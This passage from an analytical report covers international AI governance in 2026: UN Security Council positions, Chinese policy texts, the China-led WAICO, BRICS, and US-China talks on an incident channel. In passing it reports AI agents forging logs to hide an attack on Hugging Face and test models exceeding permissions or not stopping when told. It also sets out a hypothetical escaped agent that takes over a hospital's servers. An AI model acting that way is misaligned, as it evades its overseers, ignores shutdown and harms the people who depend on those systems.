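| | On risk and control | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| United States | rapid progress is no reason to pause | each government at home, sharing good practice |
| China | development and security matter equally; better regulation and emergency response | governments together, with companies subject to the law |
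| Russia | human control comes first | each state decides its own controls; talks by consensus between governments |
| United Kingdom | governments must guard against AI accidents and make companies transparent | governments, with common global standards |
| France | AI must not advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it | UN members, through shared rules and a global mechanism |

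Russia's remarks were the closest to the warnings about loss of control, but Russia agreed with the United States that each state should set its own controls. That would also let a state decide that its controls are sufficient. France came closest to what Bengio and the company heads had asked for. In the reported parts of his speech, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, did not discuss systems that escape human direction. President Xi mentioned human control at the White House the next day (Hürriyet Daily News).

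The American position on this point is less clear than some headlines suggested. Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'* reports that Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. Xinhua and dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* applies the same words to the technology's rapid advance, so in that version he opposed a pause without dismissing the danger.

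News accounts of the session describe speeches and proposals but no resolution or joint statement. A binding text was unlikely, because the United States could veto it and Russia wanted each state to set its own controls. Members might have agreed on a statement that people should keep control of advanced AI, since no permanent member spoke against the idea.

### The American objection and the reply to it

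Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", and he had said much the same at the New Delhi summit in February. The day before the Council meeting, President Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The administration objected partly because of sovereignty and partly because of competition. It saw America as the leader in AI and did not want countries without an AI industry, or rivals with one, to write rules for American companies.

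It is a serious worry that a majority of states in the General Assembly could approve strict rules for models that none of them build, and lose almost nothing by doing so. China and Russia would also help write those rules, and the United States warned about censorship in 2023 under an administration that otherwise supported the UN.

The claim that the UN exceeded its mandate is weaker. The American representative who made it in February named peace and security as one of the UN's core missions, and a model that helps someone attack a power grid is clearly a matter of security. Kratsios also told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," meaning that governments should build their own expertise first. But a panel that explains the research to countries with few experts helps them do that, and his government had voted against appointing the panel's members.

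Supporters of the UN process reply that no other forum includes everyone. The UN argued at the opening of the Dialogue that countries with advanced AI industries had written most of the existing rules and that the countries most exposed to the consequences had the least say (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)). Spain's representative said in February that no state could build the necessary frameworks by itself, and Bengio told the Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone. These are good arguments for a universal system of incident reports, since an agent that escapes from one company's computers can reach a server in any country.

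They are less persuasive for testing models or deciding when one is too dangerous to release, which a few governments could begin without waiting for the rest. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, accepted much of this. She said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*), and she urged governments and companies to start protecting children from AI without waiting for such agreement. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that his country would pursue common standards through the G20 in 2027.

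Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI with nuclear technology, which countries had also had to regulate together. The comparison is less encouraging than he intended, because the UN's nuclear agency took four years to set up even with the backing of the United States, whose 1953 proposal to the General Assembly led to its creation.

The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has not authorised any further sessions of the Dialogue, so supporters will need a new Assembly decision to continue it. The United States cannot veto that decision, but it can demand another vote and decline to take part.

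## How do China, the BRICS countries and developing countries describe the risks?

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China's government published its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The English version asks countries to make AI technologies "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Chinese text uses *anquanxing* for "secure". Its root, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so "safer" would have been an equally accurate translation.

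*Anquan* occurs six times in the Chinese text, and the English version translates it as "security" or "secure" each time. But the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), issued at a conference the following July, lists "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" in its English version. The English lists in the two documents probably translate the same Chinese terms. Someone who read only the English might conclude that China had moved from security to safety, the reverse of the change Britain later made to its institute's name.

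One of the six translations is inaccurate. China wanted AI developers to protect *shehui anquan*, the safety of society, which includes public order. The English version uses "social security", which most readers will take to mean pensions.

The double meaning makes it easier for negotiators to agree but less clear what they have agreed to. If American and Chinese officials promise to cooperate on "AI safety", the natural Chinese translation also covers data leaks, cyberattacks and threats to public order. If the Chinese side then raises those topics, an American who wants to discuss models that escape control can't object that they are outside the agreement. Negotiators can avoid the problem by naming the specific danger, as ministers did in Seoul with chemical and biological weapons.

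The translators also softened some accusations. In the Chinese version, the government opposes groups that "maliciously" obstruct other countries' AI development and measures that "maliciously" cut supply chains, but the English version omits the word both times. In Chinese, the government also condemns exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate public opinion abroad, which seems aimed at the United States. In English, it condemns using AI for that purpose, a rule that would apply equally to China.

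### China's documents from 2023 to 2025

President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General in a letter published by the United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The letter's headings include the treaty against biological weapons, although the Initiative does not mention such weapons.

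The next two documents came from the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The 2024 declaration uses "we agree" throughout but does not list who "we" are. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has no list of signatories either. Both are therefore better evidence of what China wanted than of what other governments accepted.

| | Initiative, October 2023 | Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
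|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "human decision-making and supervision" when AI is used to manage AI risks | "safety and controllability" |
| Misuse by non-state actors | terrorists, extremists, international criminal groups | the same groups | "misuse and abuse", nobody named |
| Equal access | equal rights to develop and use AI; open-source technology | equal rights, opportunities and rules; fair distribution of infrastructure | computing power, joint laboratories, training and data for poorer countries |
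| Sovereignty | suppliers respect other states' sovereignty and obey their laws | the same, plus respect for social systems, religion and culture | respect for national sovereignty |
| Technological blocs | against "exclusive groups", monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | "avoid technical barriers" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |

China's wording on control in 2023 was plainer than the Bletchley Declaration's. The Initiative makes developers responsible for keeping AI under human control but does not explain how they might lose it. China's public insistence on human control makes it seem less likely that China removed the passage about power-seeking systems from the Bletchley draft, though it could still have disliked the wording.

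None of the three documents mentions catastrophic harm, and they contain little about dangers from governments. The Initiative asks states, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI, and the two later texts do not cover it.

The Action Plan devotes one of its 13 points, the tenth, to safety and no longer mentions terrorists or human control, but it is more practical than its predecessors. It proposes a system for testing AI risks, shared information about threats, and preparation for emergencies. It also suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which could let one country accept another's test results. If a small state trusted the tester, this would spare it the cost of testing every model itself.

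The passages on blocs became milder. In 2023, the government was plainly objecting to American chip controls, then a year old. The 2025 text called for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which concedes that a country may withhold some technology. It doesn't define "sensitive", and the United States would count advanced chips as sensitive.

A small country can cite the sovereignty clauses if a foreign AI company ignores its laws, and China can cite them to make foreign chatbots obey its censorship rules.

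Later documents continued the move towards development. In September 2025 the Chinese government launched the Foreign Ministry's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) at a meeting on development. The initiative's opening line describes AI as "inherently empowering". The July 2026 conference issued two more action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

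### How Chinese specialists write about extreme risk

Chinese researchers describe worse dangers than Chinese diplomats do. In a November 2026 report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that artificial superintelligence would remain controllable. They use the term for systems that match or greatly exceed the best human performance across important fields. If people lost control of such systems, they write, the consequences could be "catastrophic or even existential".

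Their evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They also cite tests by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Zeng's own institute, in which some models exceeded their permissions or did not stop when told to. They want dangerous models tested before release, with thresholds set in advance, and they want people to be able to take over, undo changes or shut the system down. They advise caution in both research on superintelligence and its use until developers have established that it is adequately safe. These proposals are much closer to what ministers endorsed in Seoul than to anything in China's diplomatic texts.

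The report still ranks crime, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and power grids as more pressing dangers. According to the report, these already cause substantial harm, while the evidence for catastrophic risk comes mainly from tests and expert judgement. The ranking rests partly on an OECD count of incidents reported in the media, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025. A year earlier, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the same research programme, had used the OECD's monitor to put the 2024 figure at more than 7,900. The newer report warns that changes in how the OECD collects records can affect the totals, and a gap that large suggests the counts are a poor guide to trends.

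These reports are not statements of Chinese policy. Zeng works in Beijing and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, and the 2026 report carries a notice that it does not represent any country's position. But its writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions, and its publisher, the World Internet Conference, is a Beijing-based organisation with close links to the state. The group probably could not have published something the government found intolerable. Other contributors included Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and China's internet registry, along with foreigners such as a member of the British Standards Institution. The report therefore shows that specialists in China can discuss existential risk openly under semi-official sponsorship, but not that the leadership shares their view.

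The 2025 report is more political. It accuses unnamed countries of "technological blockades" and a "zero-sum game mindset", and lists export controls among the obstacles to cooperation on safety.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. He warned an audience with many delegates from developing countries about an AI "monopoly", as reported in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. It creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

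According to a Russian summary by Клерк.ру, members would exchange technology and experience, align national strategies and run joint research and education projects. A summary by the Russian news agency Tatar-inform also lists wider access to AI and the promotion of "safe, ethical and trustworthy" systems.

The only full list of the July signatories in wide circulation is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, published by Supercar Blondie, a website best known for cars. It names ten African states, twelve Asian ones including China, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus, Russia and Serbia. It fits the partial lists in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* and in Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). No G7 or EU country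 is on it, and neither is India. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya signed in July.

Nine more founding members joined later. China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China was the first to ratify it and was still working to bring the organisation into operation (Xinhua's Chinese-language service). Russia has since accepted the agreement too. Клерк.ру dates the agreement's entry into force to 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so the date may refer only to the decree.

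WAICO is outside the UN system, which is in tension with China's earlier texts. In 2023 China supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution for AI, and both Shanghai documents call the UN the main channel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. His support makes it harder to portray WAICO as a rival to the UN, though it could become one if governments turn to it instead of the UN for capacity building.

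### A bid for influence or a domestic concern?

Many outside observers regard this as a bid for influence. Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, wrote that WAICO reflects an ambition to lead global standards and the building of AI infrastructure. Outlook Business wrote that China wanted to challenge American influence over the rules. The Italian newspaper La Verità made a similar point in its headline, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe lags behind").

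These are journalists' judgements, but some facts support them. China hosts WAICO and keeps its founding treaty. Xi used the conference that launched it to criticise restrictions on chip exports, so the event also served China's trade interests. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that the conference also brought an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries. People who learn to build AI on Chinese models may keep using them, much as American cloud companies gain customers by training engineers.

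Safety language became less prominent as China gathered members, so it was probably not the campaign's main instrument. The Initiative had the firmest words on human control, while later texts put more weight on computing power, training and access. Poorer governments were asking for these things, so the offer of access explains the recruitment better than the safety language does.

The other reading is that China's safety language reflects domestic worries. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, describes China's aim as seizing rapid technological progress while guarding against "the risks of unchecked development". The article first appeared in a state magazine, so it is weak evidence on its own. Chinese regulation is better evidence because it imposes costs on Chinese companies. China issued rules for generative AI in 2023, before the Initiative, and rules for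 labelling AI-made content in 2025. In September 2026, a national standards committee published the third version of an AI safety framework, with a separate part on risks from agents. China would not have needed to keep revising technical guidance for its own engineers if it wanted only to impress foreigners.

However, regulation at home does not prove that Beijing shares the fears in the Bletchley Declaration. Labelling rules deal with deception and public trust, and the rules on generative AI also help the government keep political control over what chatbots tell people. These concerns fall under *anquan* as easily as loss of control does. Both readings can therefore be right, since domestic worries best explain the demands for controllable and traceable AI, while rivalry with Washington best explains the attacks on exclusive groups. China could give stronger evidence of its concern about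 extreme risk by letting outsiders test its most capable models and accepting limits if the models failed.

### BRICS as a group

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and now also includes South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the group's leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They wanted the UN at the centre of that governance, respect for national laws, and help for developing countries to build their own capacity. In their main summit declaration, they wrote that governance should reduce "potential risks" but did not name them.

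This resembles China's position, but Brazil, the host, had independently been arguing for something similar. Their agreement is mostly about who should make the rules. The group would find it harder to agree on which models are dangerous, since its members range from China, which has several leading developers, to Ethiopia, which has none.

BRICS members also split over WAICO. Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa signed in July 2026, while Egypt, India, Iran and the United Arab Emirates did not. India had just held its own summit for the developing world and had little reason to join a Chinese-led organisation with a similar purpose. Russia promotes its views on AI through BRICS and, Клерк.ру reports, through the UN, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and ASEAN, the South-East Asian group.

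### Exclusion as a risk

Many governments see being left out of AI as a serious danger in itself. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was concentrating power in a few companies based in even fewer countries. At an AI summit in Kigali in April 2025, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda said Africa must not be left behind and have to catch up once again. The Africa Declaration from that summit stresses "the exponential pace of development and adoption", as quoted by Natorski. If the pace is exponential, starting two years late would put a country further behind than the same delay did with electricity.

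The argument is partly economic and partly about safety. A government that only buys AI cannot easily check whether a model works in its languages, and it depends on the seller to keep the service running. Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly that service can stop. A bank in Nairobi faces the same AI-assisted hackers as a bank in London, but it may be less likely to get the model that could find its weak points before the hackers do. Natorski also notes that only a few states continuously take part in the most important work on AI governance, so the others have little say over which dangers get attention.

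The main difficulty is that widening access can add to the other risks. China's Initiative calls for open-source AI, which can help criminals as well as a university in Lusaka. A government that has never had enough access may reasonably accept that trade-off for ordinary models. The trade-off is much worse for a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen, because poorer countries with weaker health systems would probably suffer most from an outbreak.

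Some kinds of help, such as testing tools, defensive software and early warning of attacks, avoid the conflict and also address a shortage. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Rich countries were better prepared overall, but the middle- and low-income groups differed in their weaknesses, so a single aid programme would not suit them all.

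Developing countries also disagree about whom to work with. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. Paraguay was the only country to vote with the United States against the UN's scientific panel. Nigeria and Rwanda, which both signed at Bletchley, were not among WAICO's first signatories. Kenya signed at Bletchley, belongs to the network of testing institutes, supported the G7's Evian statement in June 2026 and signed the Shanghai agreement a month later. This is sensible for a country that wants training, computing power and a say in the rules, and so far nobody has made Kenya choose between these groups.

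Other countries may have less room to manoeuvre. In November 2026 the United States added five countries to its chip licensing rule. Three of them (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) were founding members of WAICO, while the other two, Singapore and Thailand, had not signed in July.

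## What have the United States and China agreed about dangerous AI?

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a promise between their governments could do more about dangerous AI than a declaration with ninety signatories. By December 2026 the two governments had made few such promises. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an *incident channel*, through which one would warn the other of a serious AI incident. The evidence for a further understanding, about military decisions, is an American official's account of a conversation.

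### Geneva and the nuclear statement

In May 2024 officials from both countries met in Geneva for the first session of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to the Chinese account relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, they discussed technological risks and global governance. China said it was willing to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards, and it objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. There is no commitment by either side in the account.

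The two delegations were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings also says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which the Chinese account does not mention. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the mismatch arose because Beijing seemed to regard the talks as another way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

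Six months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The promise covers only the decision itself, not the software that informs it, so a president could still order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. Neither government has to show the other how its command system works. Even so, the statement limits a specific use of AI, which none of the texts the two governments published in 2026 does. Little cooperation followed over the next eighteen months, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* noted.

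### The dialogue announced in Beijing

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, poultry, beef and rare earths among the results, but not AI. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the American account of the AI talks, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol". He wanted above all "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

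The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". In the remarks TAG24 reported, he spoke of AI serving human progress and did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. That probably reflects a difference of emphasis rather than a dispute. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, and China had named such groups in its 2023 governance initiative.

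The dialogue was slow to start. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that Bessent would lead the American side in a round planned for mid-September, although the Treasury would say only that the two sides "may meet in October". Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It also planned to complain about the alleged Chinese distillation of American models, and feared that a Chinese company would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

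Chinese officials, according to Chen's sources, saw the talks as a major result for the leaders' summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Reuters that the Chinese side also doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. That summer's runaway agents had been built on American models, but China's doubts may still have surprised American officials, who usually describe China as the danger.

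### Two texts from one summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

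| | American text | Chinese text (official English) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | the same, with "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
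| Warnings | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | the same, with "AI" |
| Terminology | the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | not mentioned |

The sentences on the purpose and the channel are so alike that officials must have negotiated them together. They commit the two governments to very little, because to "exchange views" is to talk, and neither text names a risk, defines an incident or specifies who would answer a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough. He also reported that Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Both governments may have counted those talks as the first exchange, which would explain why they wrote of the "next" one.

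The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two countries' armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an AI system accidentally broke into a military network, officers might need that military line of communication more than the one for AI incidents.

### What Beijing said about "super intelligence"

Before his talks with Xi, Trump had ordered American agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and his officials presented this as an agreement between the two leaders.

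Mint observed that Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description of Xi's reaction to the new American term for artificial intelligence. When a journalist asked about the term on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term" (Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that the parties could talk further to "seek consensus", which would be unnecessary if the presidents had already reached one. In the ministry's Chinese text, the spokesperson calls the new term the American side's *tifa*, or formulation, and uses the ordinary Chinese words for artificial intelligence throughout.

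The name has some practical importance because specialists normally use "superintelligence" for systems that greatly exceed human abilities. Under that definition, a channel for super intelligence incidents would arguably have covered none of the incidents of 2026. American officials clearly don't read the term that way, but a lawyer or a new administration might. The Chinese text avoids the problem.

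Other terms will be harder to agree on. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the talks to begin with basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. "Incident" needs a definition at least as much, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which could lead a Chinese official to report a leak of personal data. The quickest solution would be a list of examples that both governments accept, which wouldn't require them to agree on a theory of risk.

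### What Bessent promised and what Shenzhen produced

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare good practice in "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and in keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

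Bessent expected the two countries to compare ways to test models before release, which would go well beyond the September texts, but China had not publicly promised this. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he says the countries are establishing the channel to let either promptly warn the other, so it was apparently not yet working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

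Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, after a summit of Pacific economies there. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about the military use of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

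If accurate, this is much broader than the 2024 nuclear statement and more loosely worded. The first half covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. A warship's automatic guns, for example, fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The first half would forbid them unless switching them on counts as being "involved", and the second might not apply to them at all. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

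No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, which Rediff reports alongside Bessent's, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure it "remains under human control". He had said nearly the same in Washington two months earlier. His words are compatible with Bessent's version but don't mention the military, so nobody could use them to hold China to that version. Both governments had also opted out of the A Coruña declaration in February, which affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

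Little else is on record from Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's summary included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good, but he did not say which ones.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. VOA had expected it during or around the Shenzhen gathering, and Bessent sat beside Trump as the presidents' meeting opened. But neither VOA's later report nor The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* mentions a separate session on AI, its participants or its results. The two governments could count the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, but they would then have met the deadline without the specialists who could have compared testing methods.

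President Putin joined Trump and Xi the same day, and the three issued a short "Declaration toward Peace". *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) lists its four areas of agreement: reform of the United Nations, more refined petroleum, immunity for state officials, and the principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". None of them is about AI. Adding Russia to the 2024 promise on human control of nuclear weapons would have been a small step, since Russia's delegation had told the Security Council in September that human control comes first. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could cover AI, but they set no date for it.

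### A hospital, an agent and a telephone call

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that looks for flaws in software. The agent escapes its test environment and, searching for more computing power, gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies itself onto the servers that hold patients' records, and the admissions system fails. The United States and China have publicly agreed on only the fourth of the five steps below, and only in outline.

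1. **Detection.** The hospital sees its computers fail, and the company may or may not notice that its agent has gone missing. This could take a while, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face forged logs to hide what they had done. Neither government has publicly promised the other that it will make companies watch for such escapes.

2. **Domestic reporting.** The company has to tell Washington, and the hospital has to tell Beijing. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. This is his proposal, and the September agreement does not require it. Without such a rule the American government might learn of the intrusion from China, or from the news.

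3. **A threshold.** Somebody must decide whether the incident is serious enough for a warning. For Triolo, a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and gave an attack that shuts down a hospital as an example. Under Triolo's rule Washington would call as soon as it knew that the agent was inside. Under Chan's it could wait until admissions stopped, and by then the warning would be of little use to the patients. A low threshold has its own cost, because officials who get a warning every week may stop reading them. The governments have not published a threshold, and Bessent's word "serious" fits either proposal.

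4. **Notification.** The governments have agreed that a channel should exist, and Bessent says it should let either side warn the other promptly. Triolo would have technical staff run it, from existing AI safety bodies or new ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that an incident touching nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders.

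5. **Protection of secrets.** The hospital's engineers need to know how the agent got in and how to stop it. The same details could tell Chinese intelligence what the American model can do, and which flaw it used could help someone attack other hospitals. Washington might describe the flaw and the way to shut the agent down, and withhold everything about how the company built the model. That is one possible solution to a problem the governments have not publicly addressed. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasts would depend on how they handle it.

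The message would matter most as a way for Washington to explain its intent to Beijing. From Chengdu, an intrusion that comes from American computers and disables a hospital looks like an attack by the United States. Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and American officials would have to use the channel to persuade Chinese officials that this was an accident. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt it, because a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same message. They might be convinced by the company's logs, but sharing those would again risk revealing secrets.

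The case is harder if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download. Someone in a third country may have started it, in which case no company would know it is loose and neither government would have anything to report. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the two sides still need to settle.

Berkowitz wrote that some American commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison overstates the channel's usefulness a little, because the Cold War governments controlled their own missiles, while a government that wants to warn of a runaway agent will usually depend on what a private company tells it.

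### Why warn each other but not slow down?

Both governments can gain from stopping terrorists from using a model to make a pathogen, and neither loses ground to the other by doing so. Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors leaves both states free to have them. Both governments also have an interest in preventing runaway agents, which may do damage in either country and set off a crisis that neither wanted. China shares this concern publicly. Its internet regulator warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks" in the weeks before the September summit, Chen reported.

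A slowdown would be different because it affects who is ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both stopped, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead and China would be stuck in second place. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) describes two leaders who each seem to think time is on their side. If so, each expects to lose something from a pause. A pause is also hard to check. China would know if it received a warning, but it could not easily tell whether an American company was still training a model.

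Before the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". His claim about China is plausible but poorly supported. At the Security Council, China gave development and security equal weight, and it signed the G20 principles that discourage new rules for AI. Chinese officials also have a particular reason to distrust calls for restraint from Washington, because American chip controls already slow only China. But around the start of September, a blog linked to Chinese state media left room for limits on frontier AI, arguing that any limits should apply equally to American and Chinese models.

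Even where the two countries share interests, acting on them would affect each country differently. Keeping capable models away from non-state actors would restrict Chinese companies more than their American rivals, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Judging by the incidents of 2026, the United States would have to give most of the early warnings sent through the channel.

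### The case against expecting much

McGuire thought that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. The earlier record supports him. The 2024 Geneva session did not lead to regular meetings, and the American rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had advised the governments before the first round to keep chips out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. That may help the officials at the talks, but their governments don't separate the two subjects.

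Some Chinese commentary is also sceptical. An article published by Tsinghua CISS criticises China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue and for leaving Washington to shape much of it. It warns that strategic competition could overshadow the talks unless both governments bring their actions closer to their stated aims. That would require policy changes in both capitals, which an AI dialogue cannot bring about.

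Supporters judge the talks by a lower standard. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each country sees the risks the "low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for others. Even McGuire said talking could help both governments understand the dangers and build some confidence.

The incident channel can meet even a fairly strict standard, because it is useful if it works once. Each government only has to believe that the other would rather admit an accident than let it look like an attack, even if they do not trust each other in general. That belief will be hard to form while nobody outside the two governments knows who would answer a call. Trump and Xi could at least name those people at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December, which is expected to be their fourth meeting of 2026.

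## Do the statements follow the evidence about risk?

Two scientific projects are meant to give diplomats a shared account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is, while leaving policy recommendations to governments. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and the UN General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The second edition of the Safety Report came out in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

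### How the two reports are written

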